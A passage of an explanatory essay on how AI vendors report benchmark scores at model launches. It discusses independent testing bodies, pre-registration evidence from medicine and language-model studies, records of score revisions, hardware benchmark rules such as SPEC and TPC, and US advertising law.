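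Vendors have a legitimate reason to keep such tests private, since a model trained on published tasks could learn to pass them without behaving better elsewhere. A vendor could instead give the test in confidence to an outside organisation, which could run it on several companies' models and publish the results without the questions. A competitor would still have designed the test, but at least someone else would have examined it.

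### Exams, crash tests and audits

Wohnig and colleagues want AI testing to work more like a supervised university entrance exam. They have built a prototype of their proposed system, PeerBench, which a network of reviewers would run. Contributors would write new questions and keep them secret. Before the test, they would publish a hash of the questions and answers. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the text.

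Each model would then take the test in the same sealed computing environment, which would record all of the model's inputs and outputs. Afterwards, the system would reveal a random selection of questions so that other reviewers could check their quality and look for leaks. It would replace a fixed share of the questions each round and never reuse published ones for new scores. Reviewers would gain or lose influence according to the quality of their work, and companies would pay only for the computation.

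This would prevent several of the problems with launch tables, because a vendor couldn't train on the questions, choose its own harness or quietly discard a bad run. The sealed environment would be difficult to arrange, since vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic guard the weights of their best models and are unlikely to load them onto someone else's computers. If the models stay on the vendors' own servers, the secret questions have to be sent there, and the vendors could keep them. Replacing questions each round reduces this risk but makes the system more expensive. Wohnig and colleagues intend PeerBench to supplement public benchmarks, which seems more realistic than replacing them.

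Crash testing is a more encouraging precedent because it caught on without secret tests. Euro NCAP has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997, using common procedures that it updates periodically. Manufacturers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating. Volvo got it within months, and manufacturers began to advertise good ratings. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that stays out now appears to be hiding something.

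A similar body for AI could receive each model a week or more before launch, run the benchmarks in the launch table and commit to publishing the results whatever they were. It could run each benchmark with both a common harness and the vendor's own. Large customers could bring this about sooner by refusing to buy models without an independent rating, which would weaken vendors' incentive to inflate scores.

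The crash-test analogy is imperfect because an AI company can alter a model after the test, as the o3 case shows, whereas a car that passes is physically the same as others of its type. The tester would have to confirm that customers were getting the version it had rated, perhaps by repeating some tests after launch. Crash tests also have a fairly stable goal, while AI benchmarks can become too easy within months.

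Financial auditing shows why it matters who pays for independent checks. The United States developed common accounting rules after the crash of 1929, and in 2002, after a series of corporate scandals, it created a public board to oversee auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them. The credit-rating agency Moody's, which Wohnig and colleagues cite as an example of credible oversight, has the same weakness because bond issuers pay for its ratings. In 2017 it agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle American claims over ratings it had issued before the 2008 financial crisis. Having several sources of funding and no vendors on its board would help protect an AI testing body from this kind of pressure.

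In late 2026, several organizations test AI models, but none of them checks every score in a launch table before publication. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Vals AI regularly test new models, METR examines some for dangerous abilities, and CAISI tests some for the US government. A vendor can decide which of the testers' results to advertise. For instance, TNW noted that ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores on launch day. OpenAI's table includes only the higher one.

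## Would pre-registration work for AI model launches?

An outside tester can check a launch table only after the vendor has chosen what goes into it. With pre-registration, the vendor would make those choices before seeing any results. It would write down which tests it will run, how it will score them and which scores it will publish, then deposit this plan somewhere that records the date. Readers could later compare the launch table with the plan.

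Pre-registration is meant to stop vendors from choosing which results to report after seeing them. It doesn't fix a poor benchmark or prevent vendors from training a model narrowly for the test. Medical researchers and psychologists adopted it to deal with much the same temptation, and their experience suggests that it can work, but only if somebody checks that the published results match the registered plan.

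### Evidence from medicine and psychology

A clinical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, so researchers name one primary outcome to judge whether the treatment worked. If they name it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever measure improved. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, opened in 2000 and requires researchers to declare the primary outcome in advance.

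*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials from before and after that change. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them, and each tested drugs or supplements for heart disease.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
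| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other cardiovascular measure showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to make that their main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two trials that did report one. That is close to the 57% from before 2000, which is what we would expect if researchers in the earlier period had often chosen their outcomes after seeing the data.

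The comparison can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000, because none of the earlier trials were registered in advance and all of the later ones were. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against some other explanations. For instance, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested less effective treatments.

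Kaplan and Irvin count a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, even if it had already begun. By the start dates they list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so researchers can only have registered them partway through. That could still prevent researchers from switching outcomes if nobody had seen the results yet, but it is weaker than registering a plan at the outset.

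Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a registered report. A journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so neither the researchers nor the editor can hold back a disappointing result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

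A success rate of 96% is hard to believe, since psychologists would have to be right almost every time and have enough participants to show it. But the pre-registered format may not account for the whole gap in success rates. Researchers chose whether to use it, and those who doubted their hypothesis or wanted to repeat someone else's study may have chosen it more often. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in publication bias or false positives a plausible factor, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

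Researchers can also register a plan and then ignore it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared each article with the plan made before the trial and accepted any change that the researchers had declared. The researchers still correctly reported only 76% of their 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without disclosing that these were new.

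In 58 of the trials, Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies serious enough to send the journal a correction letter. The journals published 23 of these letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. All five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the articles did not meet.

The project shows how often researchers departed from their plans but not how much bias resulted, because it did not measure whether the switched outcomes made treatments look better. Registration is useful because it preserves the original plans, without which Goldacre and colleagues could not have found the changes.

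### An experiment with language models

Pre-registering a test of an existing AI model proves very little, because the tester can usually run the test, change the prompt and run it again before registering the plan. A medical researcher, by contrast, can't see the results of a trial that hasn't happened yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher settles the method on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model to come out.

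Their concern is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They were thinking of scientists who use language models to label data, not of vendors. To see whether such results survive a change of model, they chose two tasks in which the true effect was zero:

- **Peer reviews.** Models judged whether people or AI had written 100 reviews of scientific papers. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so all of them were presumably by people. If a model attributed 3% or more to AI, Thomas and colleagues counted a false result.
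- **Food diaries.** Models read 100 pairs of diaries, each covering two consecutive days, and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. If a model chose it in 53% of pairs or more, that counted as a false result.

They tried 11 configurations on each task. Some hinted at the desired answer in the prompt, for example by suggesting that the second day might include healthier substitutions. Others included worked examples, made the model's word choices more random or gave it ten items at once.

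Thomas and colleagues first tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, then tested six models released after that date. The first, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. For every false result, they checked whether the same configuration also produced a false result on the next model.

| Comparison | False results | Also false on the next model |
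|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| Registered test on Grok 4.20, both tasks | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The rows above also include the seven cases in the last row. Thomas and colleagues had named the decisive comparison in advance only for these seven, which are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

Luck probably explains many of the false results that disappeared. With 100 pairs of diaries, the standard error is 5 points, so a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 valid food-diary runs (24%) reached that threshold, so a configuration that had produced a false result on one model was hardly more likely than a random run to produce one on the next. On the peer reviews, only 23 of 197 valid runs (12%) gave a false result, so a configuration that had already given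 one was about twice as likely as a typical run to give another. Some of the prompts therefore seem to have pushed different models in the same direction.

Fresh tests are a fairly promising way to check launch scores. A result that someone selected because it was lucky tends to disappear when the test is repeated with new questions or a new model. A set-up that consistently favours one answer is harder to catch this way.

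Waiting for a new model would not have been enough without committing to a configuration in advance. Four of the six later models still gave a false result with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited and then tried them all could often have found one. A researcher seeking a false result would have gained only a little by choosing the configuration strategically before registering it. Even when Thomas and colleagues assumed that a researcher would register whichever configuration had worked best so far, at least 60% of the false results failed to recur.

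The method could also detect real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as reliably as a repeat test on the same model. The drawback is having to wait for an eligible model, which took a median of about ten days for someone registering on a random day during the study.

A vendor is in a different position, because it controls the new model and can test it before anyone else. The nearest equivalent would be to choose the harness, prompts and reasoning effort using an earlier checkpoint, register them, and run the final checkpoint once. But two checkpoints of one model are much more alike than models from different companies, so more of the luck in the earlier results would carry over to the final run. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time,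 at least half of the false results still failed to recur, though the numbers were small. A vendor would do better to use new questions as well as a new checkpoint.

### Protocols that already exist

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a general six-phase procedure for testing AI systems. In the first three phases, the evaluator states the purpose of the test, chooses and justifies the methods, and writes a project plan. Before collecting the main data, the evaluator deposits the plan in a repository that records the date. The plan can be public, private or shared with a trusted third party. Data collection, analysis and conclusions follow, and the final report has to explain every departure from the plan.

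Carro and colleagues illustrate the procedure with one hypothetical case and five existing studies, to which they applied it in hindsight. These cases show that people can fill in the forms, but not that doing so makes results more accurate. The procedure is mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they warn that it doesn't suit very short timelines or routine tests with settled methods. A model launch often involves both. But Carro and colleagues also say the procedure is most valuable when people will rely on the results as evidence, which is how vendors use launch scores.

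*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower standard that lists what a vendor should report when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under one criterion, the vendor must at least state what results would have changed its conclusion about risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

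In one example, a fictional vendor tells the British and American government testing bodies in advance that it will raise the risk level it assigns to the model if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Another is that testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.

In these tests, a vendor may prefer a low score on weapons knowledge, whereas at a launch it wants high scores. The criterion also covers what a score means rather than how the vendor obtained it, so a vendor could meet it and still choose its best run or most flattering metric. But the same idea could apply to marketing claims. Before testing, a vendor could record how large a lead it would need to call its model the best at coding.

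Other protocols are designed mainly to prove that nobody has altered the plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could work out the rules of imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. Before generating any results, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass marks and grading scripts into one file and calculated its hash. The software recalculates the hash whenever someone submits a change and rejects the change if the hashes differ. To fix a real mistake, Zhang has to issue a new version, leave the old one in place and flag the difference in the results.

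A hash in the author's own files doesn't prove when the author wrote them. *PRML*, a Manifund fundraising page by the founder of the project of the same name, describes software that adds an independent timestamp. The user fills in nine fields, including the metric, the dataset and the pass mark. The software hashes them, and an outside authority dates the hash. Anyone can later check the hash and its date without trusting the user.

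The founder says this proves only that the user set the pass mark before running the test, not that the result is right. It may not prove even that, since the software, as the founder acknowledges, can't yet tie a plan to evidence from the run itself. A timestamp shows that the plan existed on a certain date, but the user could have already run the test by then.

### A sample plan for a launch

The table gives an example of what a vendor might register a few weeks before announcing a model. Another vendor could reasonably choose differently, but the specific choices matter less than making them before seeing the final scores.

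| Item | What the vendor registers |
|---|---|
| Model | The final checkpoint, which is also the version customers will get. If the vendor changes it after testing, it runs every test again. |
| Benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, all 66 tasks; FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2, the 41 non-public problems; ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private games; HealthBench Professional, all questions; the vendor's own hallucination test, with its version and number of items |
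| Harness | One common harness for every model. A second score with the vendor's own harness may appear beside it, with a label. |
| Reasoning effort | The highest setting that customers can buy, for every model |
| Number of runs | Five attempts at each task, for every model. The vendor makes no extra attempts after seeing the scores. |
| Metric | The average share of attempts that succeed. For HealthBench, the score adjusted for answer length, from one named grading model. |
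| Comparators | The vendor's previous model and two named rivals. The vendor runs them itself under the same conditions. If it can't, it copies the score from a named leaderboard on a stated date and marks the different conditions. |
| Errors | If a server fails or returns nothing, the vendor repeats the attempt once. A second failure counts as a wrong answer, as do refusals, timeouts and cheating. |
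| Claims | The vendor says that its model leads on a benchmark only if a question-by-question comparison is significant at the 95% level. |
| Reporting | Every listed score appears in the launch post, including those where the model trails. If the vendor did not finish a test, it says so and gives the reason. Any other result carries the label "exploratory". |

The rule on errors leaves a lot of room for choice, because an engineer who already knows the score can easily find a reason to repeat a failed run for one model and not for another. Thomas and colleagues include a similar rule in their own template. They repeat an invalid answer once with identical settings and leave it out if it is invalid again. They also discard a model if more than half of its answers are invalid. For a launch table, it is safer to count a second failure as wrong, because leaving out failed attempts can inflate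 the score of a model that often fails on difficult tasks.

Pre-registration helps mainly because vendors promise to report every result. Readers who see only the one benchmark on which a model leads by luck will probably believe the lead, but if they see it alongside 19 others, they can recognise it as a result that luck could produce.

Under this plan, OpenAI's launch table for Astra could not have compared Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with its memory features against rivals' scores without them. OpenAI also could not have picked the best result from any effort setting. It would have had to name its source for Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, so readers could have asked which of the three published values came from that source. The plan would not have stopped an employee from pasting in the wrong figure by mistake.

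A pre-registered plan also doesn't prevent a vendor from listing only benchmarks on which it expects to do well. The vendor knows what it trained the model for and has a good idea of the scores from earlier checkpoints. One remedy is to carry over every benchmark from the previous launch unless the vendor explains in advance why it is dropping one. Another is to let an outside organisation choose some of the benchmarks.

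### Objections and possible replies

The most serious difficulty is that a vendor can test the model privately, look at the scores and then register a plan that matches them. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration". It is much easier in AI than in medicine, because a heart trial takes years while a vendor can run many benchmarks in a day.

Carro and colleagues suggest asking for comments on a vendor's pre-registration plan. If a reviewer can insist on even small changes, a vendor that has already run its tests will have to run them again. This discourages cheating, but a vendor could still guess which changes a reviewer would want.

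Unseen tasks give better protection. The vendor first deposits its plan with an outside tester, who then runs the model on questions the vendor has never seen. The vendor can still experiment on public questions beforehand, which is legitimate and may help it find a better set-up, but gains that were due to luck on those questions won't carry over to the new ones. If the tester also commits to publishing the scores whatever they are, the arrangement resembles a registered report. Doing this for dozens of scores would be expensive, so a vendor might reserve it for the few it plans to advertise most.

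Benchmarks also change quickly, and a plan may be out of date by launch day. The vendor can prepare for some changes. It might promise, for example, to use a new version of a benchmark for every model if the benchmark's makers release it at least two weeks before the launch, and otherwise to keep the old one. If something unexpected happens, the vendor can change the plan openly. The founder of PRML did this with a public test of whether the project was worth continuing. In a dated correction on the fundraising page, the founder moved the deadline from 1 December 2026 to 1 February 2027, made the test easier to pass and gave the reasons. Readers can see the change and judge whether the new test is too lenient.

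Vendors may object that publishing a plan would reveal secrets, such as a launch date or an unannounced ability. A vendor can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the plan, then revealing the plan itself on launch day. It should add a long random number to the plan before hashing it, because a competitor could otherwise hash likely plans until one matched.

If plans are hidden, a vendor could deposit ten, each with a different setting, and reveal only the one that produced the best score. This would inflate the score just as if the vendor had registered nothing. Thomas and colleagues note that one existing registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that another, the Open Science Framework, makes plans public after an embargo. A registry for AI launches could also publish how many plans each vendor has deposited for each model.

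Researchers who want to find out what a model can do worry that pre-registration could limit exploration. Good testing often requires exploration because a model may fail due to a bad prompt or a missing tool. For example, if OpenAI had committed to the original ARC-AGI-3 harness, it would have missed the two memory settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol and understated what its product could do.

Pre-registration allows this kind of work. Carro and colleagues point out that it only shows which decisions came before the results and which came after. OpenAI could have found the two settings on the public games, registered them and then tested Sol on the semi-private ones. If a vendor discovers something useful too late to register it, it can publish the result as exploratory and register the new settings for its next model. The exploratory label makes the result somewhat less useful for marketing,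 which is fair because the result deserves a little less trust until somebody repeats it.

The medical evidence suggests that some vendors would register a plan and then depart from it without saying so. Somebody would have to compare each launch post with the registered plan. In *COMPare*, each trial took between one and seven hours to check. There are far fewer major model launches than clinical trials, so an independent tester or a newspaper could easily check them all. Enforcement is harder because vendors publish their own launch posts, so no journal can reject them, and medical journals mostly didn't reject misreported trials even though they could have. The main penalty would have to come from customers and journalists who treated unregistered scores as advertising.

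### How far AI testers have adopted it

There is little sign so far that vendors pre-register the evaluations behind their launch scores. The closest evidence comes from safety reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. None gave concrete conditions, pre-registered or not, that would have overturned its conclusion about the model's capabilities. All three reports predate STREAM, and the vendors may have had unpublished internal plans.

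According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute uses pre-registration in its own evaluations and finds that it speeds up the work while maintaining quality. This is some evidence against the idea that planning ahead takes too long, although the institute, unlike a vendor, has no product to launch.

Academic AI researchers have been slow to adopt pre-registration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but that such initiatives attracted few submissions. AI conferences and journals did not require pre-registration.

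In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) listed pre-registration among the things evaluators should document, and built a database covering 635 benchmarks. The founder of PRML says the pre-registration field was empty for all of them. Reuel and colleagues fill in most of the database automatically from published sources, so a private plan would not show up. The empty fields are therefore stronger evidence that evaluators don't publicise their plans than that they don't make any.

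Vendors have one commercial reason to try pre-registration. An honest vendor loses out when buyers discount every score. If it registered a plan with a tester that holds the questions, it could prove that its score came from a typical run. It could start with the few scores in the opening paragraph of its launch post, which journalists are most likely to repeat.

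## What should a vendor disclose when it changes a score?

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wasn't surprised that OpenAI revised its launch scores, but he would like a new industry norm for such changes. He told Forlini that a company that revises a benchmark score should report what has changed about the test. This rule would cover changes a vendor makes after seeing the results, whereas pre-registration would record its choices beforehand. The rule would also be easier to adopt, because a vendor wouldn't need an outside tester or advance planning and would only have to report something it should already know.

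### A record of each change

A short record would be enough for most revisions. It would give the old and new scores, the date, the cause, the test settings before and after, and whether the vendor rescored the comparison models in the same way. To help readers judge the role of luck and selection, the record could also give the number of test items and, if the vendor reran the test, the score from every run.

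The table shows this record for Astra's hallucination rate, with values and times from Forlini's article. Blank cells mark details that OpenAI has not disclosed, going by that article and the change log in Astra's system card.

| | First change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Old value, Astra | 4.2% | 2% |
| New value, Astra | 2% | 4.2% |
| Date (Eastern time) | 3 September, between 3:11 and 5:20 p.m. | Between 5:20 p.m. on 3 September and 8:12 p.m. on 4 September |
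| Cause | | |
| Checkpoint, before and after | | |
| Reasoning effort, before and after | | |
| Harness and grader, before and after | | |
| Number of test items | | |
| Scores from other runs | | |
| Comparator, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% to 9.4% | 9.4% to 12.2% |
| Same method for both models? | | |

Even the filled cells come from an internet archive and a reporter rather than from a notice by OpenAI. Its spokesperson said that scores vary with the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run, but did not say which of these had changed. If OpenAI corrected the grader and regraded both models' answers, Astra's rate is still comparable with Sol's. If it ran the test several times and published the lowest rates, both figures are probably too low.

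A complete entry could be very short. To invent an example, OpenAI might have written that its grader had wrongly counted refusals as hallucinations, that it had regraded both models' stored answers, and that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. The next day, it would have needed a second entry explaining why it had reversed the change. A vendor that knows it might have to explain a reversal could check a correction more carefully before publishing it.

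The vendor should mark the changed number in the table as well as logging the change, because people often copy launch tables without the text around them. It should record small changes too. A 0.2-point change rarely matters, but a vendor that decides which changes are too small to mention can hide the embarrassing ones. If it has sent journalists a draft, it should tell them about anything it changes before publication.

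Vendors have good reasons to keep some details private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, recommends withholding dangerous material, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. A vendor can follow this advice and still state how many questions a test has. The guidance also suggests giving trusted bodies, such as government testers, more detail than the public gets. A vendor could give these bodies the transcripts behind a revised score on a cybersecurity test.

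### What current guidance covers

Several recent standards cover parts of this record. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft was apparently not yet final in July, when a network of government testers published guidance that linked to it.

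According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that testers document their settings, track results over time, report uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing the result for each question. Question-by-question results would be especially useful after a revision. When OpenAI cut Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score by four problems, for example, they would have shown whether the model had answered those problems incorrectly or a server had failed to return its answers.

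The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further. They argue that testers should report how much the results vary on each task and should not present a single run as proof of reliable ability. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

*Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance, comes closest to Chen's proposal. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. It says that testers who adjust a test between runs should document each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A vendor could adopt that rule for launch tables almost unchanged. But the network wrote the guidance for outside testers and left out tests of agents, which now fill much of a launch table.

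The network also distinguishes between grading answers and producing them. Testers should always grade every model the same way, but they may use different prompts or settings if they want to know the best each model can do. By this standard, OpenAI could defend giving each model its most effective level of reasoning effort, but it would have a much harder time defending the use of different grading rules for two models in the same row.

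Under ISED's guidance, both vendors and outside testers should disclose at least the model version and settings, the statistical uncertainty and any conflict of interest.

### How much vendors report now

Evaluation Cards, a database of benchmark results, gives some idea of how far current reporting is from these standards. Anka Reuel, one of its lead authors, also criticised Astra's system card. She and her colleagues looked for the minimum settings someone would need to repeat a test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agent benchmarks, they added the harness, the plan for the test and its limits.

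At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both a vendor and an outside tester had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside testers supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the vendors supplied none.

The figure for vendors probably understates how much they disclose, because automatic data collection can miss a setting explained in a footnote or a long PDF. Anthropic's system card, for instance, gives the harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts for Terminal-Bench. Some reasoning models also don't let testers set the temperature. Still, if software built to find these details misses them, a customer comparing several models probably will too.

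Readers can rarely check one published score against another, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database have results from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 52% of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance, so a gap on a short test may mean little. It can also miss important changes. If it means five percentage points, OpenAI could cut Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% without triggering a warning.

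Evaluation Cards has an optional field for whether a model or benchmark is still current or has a newer replacement. The field was blank in every entry, and it doesn't cover changes to individual scores. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the project, tells vendors in a guide, "don't silently switch metric variants".

Vendors do somewhat better in their safety reports, where they have more reason to explain their methods. Reed and colleagues compared reports on three models from spring 2025 with STREAM, the checklist for tests related to chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, when drawing up the checklist. Of its 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report.

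Individual reports did worse than those totals suggest. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. The reports omitted different information. For one virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the other two companies did the reverse. None of the reports included an example question or fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model.

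That virology test shows why the settings belong in a change record. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. If OpenAI had replaced o3's 59% with 44% without mentioning the format, readers would have thought that o3 had got much worse.

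These results may be out of date, and Reed and colleagues had to use judgement in scoring the reports. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers changes to a score after publication.

### Rules for computer hardware

Computer makers have competed over benchmark scores since the 1980s, and their industry bodies have developed much stricter rules. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes CPU 2017, a set of programs for measuring processor speed. Scores depend partly on the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. SPEC therefore has two scores. Testers must use the same compiler settings for all programs in the same language to get the base score, but can tune the settings for each program to get the optional peak score.

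A SPEC (2025) record for a server with an Intel Xeon 6517P processor lists a base score of 197 and a peak score of 203. Tuning raised the result on a video-compression program from 435 to 454 but made no difference on at least six of the other programs. ARC Prize's two harnesses for Astra serve a similar purpose, but SPEC prints both scores in the same record, so a reader who looks up one also sees the other.

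SPEC also prevents testers from publishing their luckiest run by requiring them to report the slower of two runs or the median of three. OpenAI's rule for Astra does the opposite by reporting the maximum score at any effort.

In February 2024 SPEC ruled that some results were no longer fair because Intel's compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program to make that program run faster. SPEC added a note to each affected record, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put the total at more than 2,600, mostly for one generation of Intel's server processors.

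The overall score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so speeding up one of them has a limited effect. A 50% gain on one program would multiply the total by

1.5^(1/10) = 1.041,

an increase of about 4%. That is small, but it is more than the 3% gap between the base and peak scores of the Xeon server. SPEC's response was a good one because the old numbers stayed visible and anyone who looked one up would also find the warning.

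SPEC's rules also cover how companies quote its scores elsewhere. Oracle's *Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) CPU 2017 benchmark results License* reproduces a rule that anyone who quotes a non-compliant score must clearly say that it is non-compliant. SPEC recommends adding "(nc)" after the metric's name. Tables and diagrams must include enough context that they don't mislead people who see them on their own. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to add a label inside the ARC-AGI-3 row of its launch table, because the scores for Astra and Sol came from different harnesses.

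The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) runs database benchmarks. For the main ones, a company must hire a council-certified auditor to check its result before publication, and must publish a full report on the hardware, software, settings and prices. Others then have 60 days to challenge the result, and a technical board examines any challenges. The council also polices advertising, and in 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for an advertisement claiming that its system beat IBM's, because Oracle had not yet published an audited result.

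MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware and software, relies on review by competitors. Companies submit their results in scheduled rounds, with code and logs, and the other entrants can raise objections before publication. A company can then correct an entry, withdraw it, or move it from the "closed" division, where everyone runs equivalent models, to the "open" one, which allows more changes. In the training benchmarks, a company may also copy a competitor's training settings during the review and resubmit its result. This keeps the comparison fair when one entrant has found better settings, much as rescoring the other models in a launch table would.

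### Which rules would suit AI launches?

The labelling rules would transfer most easily. Without delaying a launch, a vendor could print its score on a common test harness beside its own tuned score, mark any result from a setting that customers can't buy, and leave old scores visible with a note. MLPerf labels systems as on sale, coming soon or only for research. Such labels would have helped readers of Meta's Llama 4 announcement, which advertised the score of a model that people could not download.

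Review by competitors could work too. OpenAI and Anthropic have the expertise to find mistakes in each other's tables, and a strong reason to look for them. They are unlikely to share results with each other before a launch, so the review would probably have to come afterwards. A vendor could mark its scores as provisional for a few weeks, publish its settings and respond to objections in its change log. Competitors might raise trivial objections to create bad publicity, so a neutral body would have to decide which objections had merit.

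Full audits would be harder to arrange. The TPC has used its best-known benchmark since 1992, but AI benchmarks can become too easy within a year, so an auditor would constantly need to learn new tests. The auditor would also have to finish in the short time between the final checkpoint and the launch. As with pre-registration, a vendor could request an audit of only the few scores it plans to advertise most.

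SPEC's ruling against Intel would be especially hard to repeat for an AI model. Experts can examine a compiler and find the step that speeds up one particular program, but a model's weights contain no such step. Outsiders also rarely see the training data, which is why the dispute over Motif was so hard to settle.

AI benchmark makers also have less power over vendors than SPEC and the TPC do. Computer companies are members of those two bodies and accept their rules in return for using the bodies' names and official results. But anyone can download many AI benchmarks and publish a score without permission. Makers of tests with private questions have more power. ARC Prize, for instance, could refuse to confirm a vendor's score unless the vendor agreed to list the harness beside it.

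### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. Since a 1972 case involving Pfizer, it has required companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must already have those tests. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, but the claim has to be important enough to affect customers' decisions.

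A benchmark score in a launch post seems to be this kind of claim, since it is a specific number used to promote a product. A vendor that publishes 2% should therefore already have a test result that supports it. Pasting in a figure from the wrong run by mistake could still be a violation, although the FTC would be unlikely to take action if the company corrected the figure within a day.

Workado sold a tool for detecting text written by AI and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against the company, alleging that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than guessing if half of the texts were by AI. According to the FTC, Workado had said that it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing.

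The FTC finalized its settlement with Workado in August 2025. The company may not make claims about the accuracy of such products unless it has reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to email customers about the settlement. As with a launch table, a score from one set of conditions can mislead people who will use the product in others. But Workado's 45-point gap is far larger than most disputed differences between AI models, and we can't tell from this case how the FTC would treat a two-point lead obtained with a better harness.

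The bigger limitation is that this rule requires companies to have evidence but not to publish it. OpenAI could keep a complete file on every Astra score and satisfy the FTC without filling in any of the blank cells in the change record. Competitors can sue over false advertising, which might make such files public, but a lawsuit takes far longer than a model remains the newest version.

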